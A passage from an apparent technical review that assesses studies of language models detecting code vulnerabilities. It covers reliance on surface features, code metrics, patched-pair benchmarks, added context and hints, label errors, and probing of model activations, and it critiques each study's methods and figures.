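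In another example, Chat-bison first called the program that replaces ampersands vulnerable because a string of more than 32 characters could overflow the buffer. The verdict was right, but the reason was wrong because the program rejects such strings. After the researchers added blank space to the code, the model said that the buffer was large enough and the program was safe. Both explanations were about the size of the buffer, which hadn't changed, so neither can account for the switch. The blank space may not have caused it either, since the model's answers sometimes varied between identical runs.

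Ullah and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when it is correct and leads to the correct answer. Faithful reasoning in this sense is useful to a programmer, who needs to know what to repair, but it doesn't show that the model used the stated reasons. Similarly, a wrong explanation makes the answer less useful without showing that the model relied on surface features. To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers have to change the code and see whether the verdict changes, or take measurements inside the model.

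## Direct tests for reliance on surface features

Direct tests provide fairly good evidence that small models trained to find vulnerabilities rely at least partly on surface features. The evidence for larger models is weaker, and some of the most striking results show only that surface features are enough to score well on a particular dataset.

A surface cue can be enough to score well on a dataset even if a model doesn't use it. Suppose most vulnerable functions in a dataset call `memcpy` and most sound ones don't. A program that only searches for the word `memcpy` will score well. A language model with the same score may be doing the same thing, or it may be tracing the length of every copy and making its mistakes on different functions. We can't tell which from the score alone.

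Researchers can test whether a model uses a cue by changing the cue while keeping the flaw, or by fixing the flaw while keeping the cue, as in a patched pair. If the verdict changes with the cue rather than the flaw, the model is using the cue. RustMizan added misleading comments, and Lu and colleagues rewrote programs, to change the cue while keeping the flaw, but both changes also made the code harder to follow.

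### Counting variables and branches

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested whether very simple features are sufficient. They used code metrics, which are counts and measurements that programmers have applied to software since the 1970s. Their 23 metrics include:

- 12 measures of complexity, such as the number of loops, return statements and local variables;
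- five signs of careless code, such as `goto` statements and function results that the program ignores;
- three counts of memory operations, such as how often the code follows a pointer;
- three measures of the size and shape of the code's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure.

An automated tool then spent ten minutes building a classifier from conventional machine-learning methods, using only these 23 numbers for each function. Weissberg and colleagues compared this classifier with five language models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. The test used PrimeVul, which has about 224,500 functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. They also tried two general models without fine-tuning, on a sample of 2,000 functions.

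| Detector | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7 |
| Code metrics | 7 million | 20.3 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.6 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (not fine-tuned) | undisclosed | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o (not fine-tuned) | undisclosed | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | none | 4.4 |

The metrics classifier did about as well as the best language model. With only the number of local variables as input, it still reached more than 90% of the F1 score it got with all 23 metrics.

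These metrics can't capture why a function is unsafe. Both versions of `read_name` have two local variables, so a classifier that counts only local variables must classify them the same way. The patched version has one more `if` and one more `return`, so a classifier that predicts higher risk for more branches would rate it as slightly more dangerous than the unpatched version.

Code metrics alone can match the best fine-tuned models on PrimeVul. However, all the scores are low, and Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics may do comparatively well because the dataset leaves out context that a better model could use.

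### Do the models use what the metrics measure?

Weissberg and colleagues also looked for evidence that the five fine-tuned models use the same kind of information. They ran four tests:

1. They tried to calculate the metrics from the list of numbers into which each model converts a function before giving its verdict. This worked well for most metrics, so the models had access to the information.
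2. They added the metrics to that list and retrained the last part of each model. The F1 scores changed by less than 0.14 percentage points on average.
3. They compared the metrics with the models' predictions and found that the two were correlated.
4. They took real changes to each function from its project's history and checked whether the predictions changed along with the metrics.

The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model's internal representations already contain most of the metrics, adding the metrics again should make little difference, whether or not the model uses them. The third result is only a correlation, and a model that detected real flaws would also produce this correlation if complex functions have more flaws.

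The fourth test comes closest to showing use. For each change to a function, Weissberg and colleagues recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δy. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates this change from the changes in the 23 metrics. Calling the estimate Δs, they measured the fit with

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² ÷ Σ(Δy − average Δy)²

An R² of 1 means the metrics account for all the variation in how the predictions changed, and 0 means they account for none. R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul. It was close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, the two largest fine-tuned models.

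Weissberg and colleagues describe the results for the three smaller models as a causal dependency. That is a little too strong, because real changes to a program never alter a metric alone. Adding ten lines with an unchecked copy, for example, raises several metrics and introduces a flaw, so a model that noticed the flaw would also change its prediction. The researchers used real changes to avoid unnatural code, and they acknowledge that unmeasured factors could make the metrics look more influential than they are. A cleaner test would add a few unused variables, which changes the variable count but not the program's behaviour.

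Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the two larger models use other simple features, since more sophisticated analysis should have produced better scores. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Code metrics are enough to match these two models' scores, yet the experiment found no sign that the models depend on them. The fourth test also didn't include GPT-4o or any other general model.

### Learning what code does instead of why it is unsafe

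Some kinds of code have more vulnerabilities than others, so a model could learn to recognise code that manages memory or handles network messages and call all of it vulnerable. *The Semantic Trap* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning teaches models to do this. The surface feature here is the general purpose of the code, which the paper calls the functional pattern.

Two datasets contained the same 24,758 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In one, the safe examples were patched versions of vulnerable functions. In the other, they were an equal number of unrelated functions. A model can use a function's purpose to tell vulnerable code from unrelated code, but this doesn't help with patched pairs because both versions have the same purpose.

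Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset and then tested every model on both. The table gives the range across the five models, as reported in the first version of the paper.

| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in test | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
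| Unrelated | Unrelated | 80–84% | 20–22% | 79–82% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 90–97% | 87–94% | 56–57% |
| Patched | Patched | 62–77% | 55–64% | 54–59% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 66–80% | 69–80% | 50–53% |

About 56% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a program that labelled every function vulnerable would be about 56% accurate. The models trained with unrelated code did no better than that on patched pairs, although they had looked competent on tests that resembled their training data. The features they had learned to rely on were still present after the fix. Training on patched pairs helped very little, and two of the five models trained that way scored below 56%.

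However, these models may have missed the fixes because they had memorised vulnerable functions, not because they had learned that, say, network code is dangerous. The two tests draw on the same collection of vulnerable functions, so a model should flag about the same share in each. Yet the models trained with unrelated code flagged 80–84% in one test and 90–97% in the other. A likely explanation is that the researchers split each dataset into training and test sets separately. If so, about nine in ten of the vulnerable functions in the patched-pair test would already have appeared in the other dataset's training set. The models may then have flagged a patched function because it was nearly identical to one labelled "vulnerable" in training.

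Huang and colleagues also made seven kinds of edit that don't change what a program does, such as renaming the function, adding comments and inserting code that never runs. On out-of-bounds writes, the edits reduced the share of vulnerable functions that Qwen2.5-Coder flagged from 98% to 76%, and the share of patched functions it flagged from 96% to 73%. Since only the text had changed, these drops are direct evidence that the model's verdicts depended on surface features. The figures combine all seven edits, so they don't show which ones mattered. Accuracy stayed at about 50%.

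### How the later version softened the claim

The first version of *The Semantic Trap* stated that fine-tuned models "rely heavily" on shortcuts when a patch changes little. The later version, retitled *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, is more cautious. Huang and colleagues measured how similar each vulnerable function was to its patched version using CodeBLEU, which compares wording, grammatical structure and data flow. Qwen3-8B correctly judged 54% of functions in the most similar pairs and 64% in the least similar pairs they analysed.

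The pattern held for all five models, but similarity correlated only very weakly with correct answers (−0.03 to −0.07). The correlation was statistically significant mainly because the test had thousands of functions. Huang and colleagues now call it a "weak but systematic bias". They also acknowledge that nearly identical pairs are harder even for a human expert to tell apart. A model that understood vulnerabilities imperfectly would also do worse on these pairs, so the result is poor evidence of a shortcut.

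The later version also compares models fine-tuned to give only a verdict with models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning. When Llama 3.1 8B had been trained with unrelated code, reasoning mostly made it answer "vulnerable" less often. It flagged 65% of patched functions instead of 94%, which Huang and colleagues present as a significant improvement, but it also flagged 69% of vulnerable functions instead of 97%. The difference between the two shares, which measures how well the model tells the versions apart, grew only from about 3 points to 5.

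Huang and colleagues found no significant correlation between similarity and correct answers for the models that wrote out their reasoning. These models may no longer have relied on the size of the change, or the result may be a floor effect. Their accuracy was only 50% to 56% at every level of similarity, so it had little room to fall and a real effect would have been hard to see. The researchers therefore conclude that reasoning reduces the measured dependence on similarity but may not remove it.

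Edits that preserved behaviour changed these models' F1 scores by about one point, while the scores of models that gave only a verdict fell by 4 to 7 points. This is better evidence that training with reasoning reduces reliance on surface features, though the models trained this way also missed many more vulnerabilities.

### What fine-tuning changes

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, argue that fine-tuning changes how readily a model answers "vulnerable" without improving its understanding of security. They used 417 pairs of Linux kernel code samples from before and after a patch, often with related functions and type definitions from other files. They tested eight models without fine-tuning and 15 fine-tuned versions, made by training three models on each of five vulnerability datasets. Each model judged the code once without a hint and once with the suspected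 CWE type named.

The table shows how often some of these models were right on code from before 2025. If a model ignored the code and answered "vulnerable" at a fixed rate, its scores on the vulnerable and patched versions would add up to 100%. For example, a model that answered "vulnerable" 90% of the time would be right on 90% of the vulnerable code and 10% of the patched code.

| Model | Vulnerable, no hint | Patched, no hint | Vulnerable, CWE named | Patched, CWE named |
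|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 96.1% | 4.5% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | 8.0% | 91.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 75.9% | 21.2% | 92.3% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.2% | 10.5% | 20.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 68.2% | 26.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 94.9% | 5.4% |
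| Qwen3 4B | 1.6% | 36.6% | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on LineVul | 22.3% | 75.2% | 24.2% | 77.1% |

Nearly every pair of figures adds up to about 100. The exception is Qwen3 4B before fine-tuning, which usually gave no verdict. Fine-tuning made it answer, and its average score rose from about 12% to as much as 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Llama 3.1 called almost everything safe after fine-tuning on PrimeVul and almost everything vulnerable after fine-tuning on VDISC. Neither dataset improved its ability to tell the two versions apart.

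Llama's reversal is evidence against Zibaeirad and Vieira's conclusion that each model's original tendency outweighs the effect of fine-tuning. They also write that fine-tuning often amplified DeepSeek-R1's tendency to answer "vulnerable", but all five fine-tuned versions leaned towards "safe". Comparing these with the untuned model is unreliable anyway, because they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter version and the untuned scores come from the 7-billion one. Their results do support the narrower claim that fine-tuning changed the models' tendencies without improving detection.

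Naming the CWE type didn't help much either. Averaged over older and newer code, it raised CodeLlama's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, the largest gain among the untuned models, and lowered Llama's by 4.9. Mistral flagged most of the code without a hint and called most of it safe with one, but it was no more accurate. A hint can therefore greatly change a model's answers without giving it any knowledge it can use.

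The paper also reports that fine-tuning made DeepSeek-R1 better at naming the broad family of a flaw, even though its detection got worse. It treats this as a sign that detection and understanding are separate abilities. But one family accounts for 60.2% of the flaws from 2025, so a program that always named that family would almost match the best untuned model, StarCoder2, which scored 61.0%. Some of DeepSeek-R1's improvement may come from learning which answer is most common.

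Zibaeirad and Vieira didn't test how changing a surface feature affects the models' answers, so their study can't show that models use such features. If a model answers "vulnerable" 96% of the time, its answers may hardly depend on the code at all. The results do show that the models, which were mostly small or old, couldn't recognise the fix when given a simple prompt. Opus 5.5 did much better on the patched pairs in SBVUL, where it could open other files and check suspected vulnerabilities.

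### Questions about how the code works

A model that understands a flaw should also be able to answer simpler questions about the same code, such as which variables affect a function call. In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 9,401 multiple-choice questions of this kind. They used small C programs from Juliet and replaced names that gave away the answer, such as "good" and "bad", with neutral words such as "cat" and "apple".

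Two types of question are about structure, meaning how parts of the code affect each other. The other three are about semantics, which here means what happens to the flaw when the code changes. The examples below apply each type to `read_name`. The scores are for the two strongest models, prompted without worked examples.

| Type | Example | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow (structure) | Does changing `len` affect the call to `save_name`? | 60.6% | 63.2% |
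| Control flow (structure) | Does changing the new `if` in the patched version affect the `memcpy` call? | 65.2% | 74.0% |
| Counterfactual (semantics) | After this edit, is the function safe, safe but no longer working, or vulnerable? | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Goal-driven (semantics) | Which condition prevents the overflow and still saves the name? | 31.2% | 2.7% |
| Predictive (semantics) | Which type of flaw, if any, does this edited version trigger? | 19.6% | 28.9% |

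Some of the low scores come from "unknown" answers, which Llama and GPT-4 both gave often on the goal-driven questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's score on these questions from 2.7% to 29.1% but lowered GPT-4's from 31.2% to 1.5%. These swings suggest that the format of the question mattered a great deal.

Some of the smaller models seemed to treat everything in a program as connected. On the data-flow questions, CodeGemma got none right when the two pieces of code were unrelated, 74% right when one directly affected the other, and all ten right when the connection ran through four steps. Longer connections should be harder to trace, so CodeGemma probably wasn't tracing them.

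Li and colleagues also calculated consistency scores. For the structural questions, the formula is

consistency = questions where the model got the structure and both verdicts right ÷ all questions

"Both verdicts" means the model called the unsafe version of the program vulnerable and the safe version safe. For goal-driven questions, only the verdict on the safe version has to be right, and for predictive questions, only the verdict on the unsafe version. Every model averaged below 50% on the semantic questions, and some scored zero on the goal-driven ones.

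Li and colleagues take a consistency score of zero as evidence that a model's correct answers didn't reflect real understanding. But CodeQwen was bound to score zero because it didn't judge any safe programs correctly, even though it answered 34% of the goal-driven questions correctly. Llama 3.1 405B judged only 24% of the safe programs correctly, which limits its consistency on structural questions to roughly 24%, however well it follows the code. A better measure would be how often a model understood the structure of the programs it had judged correctly.

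The benchmark also includes programs where the dangerous code is on a path that never runs. Many models still tended to call these programs unsafe, which Li and colleagues interpret as pattern matching. This could be a good test of whether models rely on suspicious-looking text, since the text remains but the danger is gone. But five of the eleven models called at least 98% of the ordinary unsafe programs vulnerable and judged fewer than 1% of the safe ones correctly. They apparently answered "vulnerable" almost regardless of the code, so their answers here are little evidence that they relied on the suspicious text. The test would be convincing for a model that called a program safe, then called it vulnerable after someone added dangerous-looking code that never runs. The published totals don't show how often this happened.

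### Experts use cues too

One objection to all these studies is that human experts also use surface features, reasonably, to decide where to look first. Many of the tests also required an immediate answer. Huang and colleagues told models to give only a verdict, without explanation, and Li and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens. A person who had to judge each function at a glance would also rely on surface features.

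How much a cue is worth depends on the question. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of vulnerable code with the cue ÷ share of sound code with the cue)

After Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with unrelated code, it flagged 80.5% of the vulnerable functions and 20.6% of the sound ones in the test with unrelated code, so a flag multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by 3.9. In a collection like PrimeVul, where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable, a flag would raise the probability to about 10% if the model performed equally well there. That would help a reviewer decide what to read first, but about nine out of ten flags would be false alarms.

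On patched pairs, the same model flagged 95.6% of the vulnerable functions and 91.4% of the patched ones, so an alarm raised the odds that a function was vulnerable by only about 5%. The model's alarms are useful for choosing which functions to inspect, but they barely help in deciding whether a particular function still has its flaw.

It is a mistake to rely on a surface cue instead of making the check it should prompt. The `memcpy` in `read_name` is a good reason to look for a limit on `len`, but it is not a reason to report an overflow of `name` in the patched version, which adds that limit on line 5. Similarly, a variable called `checked_len` may suggest that a check exists, but a careful reviewer would look for the check before relying on the name. Weissberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction, concluding that code metrics can help identify potential problems but can't accurately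 pinpoint vulnerabilities.

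## What changes when the model is given context, a hint or the line itself

To tell whether a suspicious `memcpy` is safe, a reviewer has to look for the check that would make it safe, but many tests leave out the code where that check would be. Researchers can give a model what it may have been missing, such as the surrounding code, a prompt to look at each line, or the faulty line itself. If the model then succeeds, it probably failed earlier because it lacked what they added.

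The main experiments that give the model missing information usually also add hints, change the scoring or train an extra classifier, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from that information.

### Can anyone judge a function on its own?

Some flaws can't be seen in the function that developers later fix. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the MariaDB database. The faulty function contained a single statement, `return true;`, which the fix replaced with `return used_tables() == 0;`. The function reports whether an expression is constant. MariaDB's query planner relied on its wrong answer, and the database crashed. A reader who doesn't know how the rest of the program uses the answer can't tell which version is right.

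Functions labelled secure are also hard to judge without context. Risse and colleagues needed outside information to confirm every one of the 151 real flaws in their sample. They also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82 of them.

So a yes/no question about an isolated function often has no definite answer, but the function can still contain evidence. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models on patched pairs without surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same verdict in about 80% of 1,000 pairs. In the remaining pairs, it labelled both versions correctly 177 times and reversed them 19 times. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 254 and 37. If the code contained no useful information, correct and reversed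 answers should be about equally common.

The models may have treated an added check as a sign of safety, but that is reasonable. Missing context therefore doesn't explain all of the low scores. It is unclear how much it does explain, because Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well human experts do on the same pairs.

A better question would allow a conditional answer. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) proposes reporting both the root cause of a flaw and the context in which it would be real. For `read_name`, a good finding would be that the copy overflows if a caller passes on a packet whose first byte exceeds 32. Someone can then check the callers instead of relying on the model to guess about code it wasn't given.

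### CORRECT: context, hints and a new way of scoring

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests without context have understated how well language models detect vulnerabilities. It disputes the common beliefs that models do no better than chance, that they can't tell patched code from vulnerable code, and that larger models do no better than smaller ones.

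One of their examples is a function that keeps a running length in a variable too small for more than 64 KB of text. The fix gives the variable a larger type. GPT-4o still classified the patched version as vulnerable, on the grounds that `erealloc` might fail and return NULL. That objection would be valid for the standard function `realloc`, but this program's `erealloc` stops the program when it fails, which the code given to GPT-4o didn't show.

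To test models with more context, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORRECT from 2,000 vulnerable functions and their patched versions, covering 364 projects and 99 CWE types. They tested 13 models on 400 of these pairs. Each prompt included the functions that the target function calls, the functions those call, and the relevant type definitions and global variables. This context averaged about 13,000 tokens, eight times the length of the target function. It left out callers, although Risse and colleagues found that 40% to 47% of flaws depended on the arguments callers pass in.

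GPT-4o then judged each explanation against the CVE entry and the fix. A "vulnerable" verdict on vulnerable code counted as correct only if the explanation included the real flaw. A "vulnerable" verdict on patched code counted as a false alarm only if the tested model reported the flaw that the patch had fixed. If it reported something else, then under the stricter of two scoring schemes it was told to disregard that finding and look again, up to four times.

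| Disputed belief | Function only, verdict scored | CORRECT, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | Most models 50–55% accurate | DeepSeek-R1 67% accurate, smaller models about 60% |
| Can't recognise a fix | Precision 50–55% for nearly all models | Precision near 80% for the largest models |
| Size doesn't matter | An 8-billion-parameter model about level with DeepSeek-R1 | Scores rise with size |

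The two columns differ in scoring as well as context. Suppose a model labels all 800 versions vulnerable. It correctly describes the real flaw in 200 of the 400 vulnerable versions, reports that same flaw for 50 of the patched ones, and reports something else for the rest. Scored on its verdicts, its accuracy and precision are both 50%. If its answers are the same at the end of CORRECT's procedure, its accuracy is 69% and its precision 80%, much like DeepSeek-R1's.

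CORRECT's scoring is arguably fairer, since a report about some other flaw doesn't show that the model missed the fix. But the improvement can't all be credited to context. Li and colleagues also tested models with context under the old scoring, which would help to separate the effect of context from the effect of the new scoring. However, they base their replies to the three beliefs on the conditions in the table.

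The prompt also contained strong hints: the correct CWE type, `//potential` comments marking the statements connected to the flaw, and an instruction to focus on those statements. A model given only the function would normally have to find them itself.

Even with this help, the best models found and explained only about half of the flaws. They may have missed some because they weren't shown the functions that call the code, and some of the misses may be errors in GPT-4o's marking, which was right in 91 of the 99 cases the researchers checked. But a model that knows the type of flaw and roughly where to look should only have to work out what goes wrong. CORRECT is therefore also evidence that models lack mechanistic knowledge or can't apply it to a particular program.

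### How well the three replies hold up

CORRECT shows that the models did better than chance under these conditions. DeepSeek-R1 classified both versions correctly in 37% of pairs. A model that reported the named flaw in the marked lines at random, half the time, would get about 25% of pairs right.

The reply about patches is the strongest. Li and colleagues read the explanations for patched code on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed, so one of them had to be wrong. In 29 of 37 cases, the mistaken model's explanation mentioned the fix but treated it as insufficient, and in the other eight it didn't mention the fix. Six times, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. These errors don't look like reactions to familiar text. However, the sample excludes every case where both models made the same mistake, and overlooked fixes may be more common there.

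Verdicts alone are a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions of a pair (0.86) but only weakly with how often it got the pair right (0.16). A small model that flags nearly everything can therefore look as good as a large one. But CORRECT also requires a correct explanation, which may favour large models whether or not they are given context. Scores rose clearly with size only for the four groups of flaws that models handled best.

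### Adding context without the hints

Surrounding code on its own has helped much less. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on vulnerable functions alone, with the functions they call, or with the functions that call them. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 98% of the vulnerable functions in every condition. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 74% when it saw only the function and 54% of the same functions when it also saw the code they call. Three of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in all three the models did better with less context.

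But the test included only vulnerable functions, so the scores can't show whether the extra code made GPT-4.1 Mini worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code or only less likely to report a vulnerability.

The researchers who described the MariaDB flaw ran a more balanced test. When they gave two small fine-tuned models the raw surrounding code, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points in all six comparisons. They then had a language model select the relevant context and trained another model to reason about it. Accuracy on PrimeVul rose to 68%, compared with 57% for the better small model given only the function. Selecting the context without training the model to reason about it brought no such gain. Missing context may therefore be an obstacle, but supplying it helps only a model that can pick out what matters.

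Stronger models may not need special training for this. On PrimeVul's pairs, Opus 4.8 got 9% right when given only the function, while the newer Opus 5.5 got 39% to 42% in SBVUL, where it could open other files. The model and the procedure differed as well as the context, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How wrong labels can create a gap

Suppose a test labels 100 functions vulnerable, but only 60 contain a flaw. A model that calls all 100 vulnerable and finds the right line in every real case will score 100% on detection and 60% on localisation. The gap comes entirely from the 40 mislabelled functions, where the test counts a false alarm as correct but there is no flaw to locate.

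Errors on this scale are common. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) cites earlier audits that found 20% to 71% of labels wrong in widely used datasets. Risse and colleagues report that more than half of the wrong labels in Devign arose because its creators searched developers' notes for security-related words, which also picked up changes that fixed no vulnerability.

*VulValidate* (2026) checked about 35,800 labels in three datasets using evidence from running code. It confirmed 57% of them and corrected 19%, and most of the rest remained undecided. It then rescored five existing detectors with the corrected labels. F1 fell for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul, so the corrections gave no sign that wrong labels had been hiding the detectors' ability.

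This may partly be because the detectors had learned from the same kind of wrong labels. After retraining on corrected labels, four of the five improved on each dataset. F1 also tends to fall when a test contains fewer vulnerable functions, regardless of the detector.

Wrong labels can't explain every poor localisation result. Li and colleagues checked 50 of CORRECT's pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels accurate. The labels in SBVUL, RustMizan and VulDetectBench are also comparatively reliable.

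### Making the model look at every line

Before CORRECT, much of the same team tried to improve localisation without adding any information about the code. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model reading a long file to a student who knows the answers but makes mistakes because the exam is long. Their method, LOVA, directs the model's attention to each line in turn.

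Attention here is a measurable quantity. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. LOVA uses these weights as follows:

1. It numbers the lines of the code, asks the model to find vulnerabilities, and records how much weight each line receives.
2. It repeats the request once for every line, adding an instruction to pay attention to that line.
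3. It calculates how the added instruction changed the weights on the chosen line and on the instructions themselves.
4. A separate small neural network, trained on code with known faulty lines, uses these changes to estimate how likely each line is to be faulty.

The idea came from a trial with a single program, where the researchers had inserted a flaw on line 70. The model flagged lines 18, 82 and 92 instead. When they told it to pay attention to line 70, it found the flaw. The same instruction didn't cause a false alarm on the version without the flaw.

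The table shows how often the top-ranked line was correct when Llama 3.1 8B named the faulty lines directly and when LOVA ranked the lines. To get a ranking from the direct answers, the researchers asked the model ten times and combined its answers.

| Code | Average lines | Plain answers | LOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C functions (Big-Vul) | 60 | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| C files | 230 | 5.1% | 35.8% |
| Java functions | 23 | 34.6% | 56.2% |
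| Java files | 168 | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Python functions | 29 | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Python files | 203 | 13.2% | 19.6% |

In each language, the relative gain was larger for whole files than for single functions. This suggests that the model had been failing to find the relevant code, since the method gave it no new facts about the program or about vulnerabilities and helped more when there was more code to search. The higher scores on smaller programs in RustMizan also support this explanation.

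On the C functions, LOVA raised precision from 7.8% to 37.6%, but recall fell from 43.4% to 13.2%. The published averages imply that the plain method named roughly 22 lines in a typical 60-line function, while LOVA named one or two. About four of the 60 lines were faulty, so picking lines at random would give a precision of about 7%, and the plain method did hardly better than that. LOVA helped mainly by discarding lines that weren't faulty, though it also discarded many faulty ones.

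The small neural network may also account for much of LOVA's improvement over the plain method. It was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test code, whereas the plain method had no such training. Li and colleagues didn't test a version that trained the network without directing attention to each line, so their results can't show that directing attention caused the improvement. Every test program contained a flaw, so the study doesn't show how LOVA would behave on code without flaws.

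### Giving the model the true line and type

If a model explains a flaw badly because it has picked the wrong line, giving it the right one should fix the explanation. Le and Huynh tested this with X-LocVul, which passes each function through three small models. One detects the vulnerability and predicts its type, another predicts the faulty line, and the third, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, explains the flaw.

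The model explained each of 50 vulnerable functions, five from each of ten families of CWE types, under four conditions. Two people rated the 200 explanations without knowing which condition each came from. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities and noted whether it contained unsupported claims.

| Supplied with the function | Root cause | Evidence | Type | Repair | Unsupported claims |
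|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Predicted line and type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| True line and type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

Le and Huynh made 15 comparisons, and three differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The predicted line improved the evidence score, and replacing predictions with the true line and type improved the evidence and type scores. The small rise in the root-cause score wasn't significant after this correction, and the predicted type didn't help.

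Both improvements from true information could have come from copying. The prompt contained the right line and type, so an explanation that repeated them would look better grounded and better classified. The scores for root cause and repair, which require more than copying, stayed below 2 out of 5. Finding the line therefore wasn't this model's main obstacle. Even with the right line, it apparently couldn't work out what was wrong, and it kept making claims that the code didn't support.

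No condition supplied the true line without the true type, so their separate effects are unknown. The sample included only functions for which the system answered in all four conditions, which may have excluded harder cases.

The result probably doesn't carry over to the strongest models. In SBVUL, when a model identified a correct statement, its explanation was right at least 94% of the time. But the models had found those statements themselves, perhaps because they understood the flaw. A much better test would be to give such a model the true line for the flaws it misses.

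Le and Huynh also tested whether learning about flaw types helps a detector. They trained one version to predict each flaw's CWE type along with its verdict, and another to do the same with randomly shuffled types. The shuffled version did at least as well, with an F1 of 8.2% against 7.7%, so any benefit from the extra task didn't come from the meaning of the types.

The next table lists each result with the explanation it favours. Search failure is a possibility separate from the three main explanations, because a model may have learned how a flaw works and still never examine the right line.

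| Result | Explanation it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risse and colleagues: 82 of 90 "secure" functions would be vulnerable in some program | The test | Strong for yes/no questions about isolated functions |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk: when verdicts on a pair differ, they are usually the right way round | Against the test as the only cause | Moderate |
| CORRECT: higher scores with context | The test | Moderate, because hints and scoring changed too |
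| CORRECT: about half of the flaws missed despite the hints | Missing knowledge, or failure to apply it | Moderate |
| *VulValidate*: scores fall with corrected labels | Surface features learned from wrong labels | Weak, and only for trained detectors |
| LOVA: larger relative gains on longer code | Failure of search | Weak, because of the extra trained network |
| X-LocVul: poor root-cause scores with the true line and type | Missing knowledge, or failure to apply it | Moderate for one very small model |

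## What the model's internal activations encode

Researchers who have a copy of a model can measure its internal activations as well as read its answers. These measurements show that small open models process vulnerable code and its patched version differently, even when they give both the same verdict. But something other than the flaw may cause this difference, and there is little evidence that the models use the difference to reach their verdicts.

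### Activations and probes

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of layers that each update it using the surrounding text. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, with 2,304 activations per token at each layer.

Nobody can make sense of such a list by looking at it, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. To build one for vulnerabilities, they run labelled functions through the model, record the activations and train the probe to predict the labels. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

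score = weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + …

If the score is above a threshold, the probe labels the function vulnerable. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might learn to detect vulnerabilities itself, and its success would reveal little about the model.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might read a function's length from the activations of a model whose verdicts don't depend on length. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this inability to show use as a main limitation of the method, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also urge care about what the presence of information can prove. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment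 in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the model's task.

### Which tokens affect the verdict

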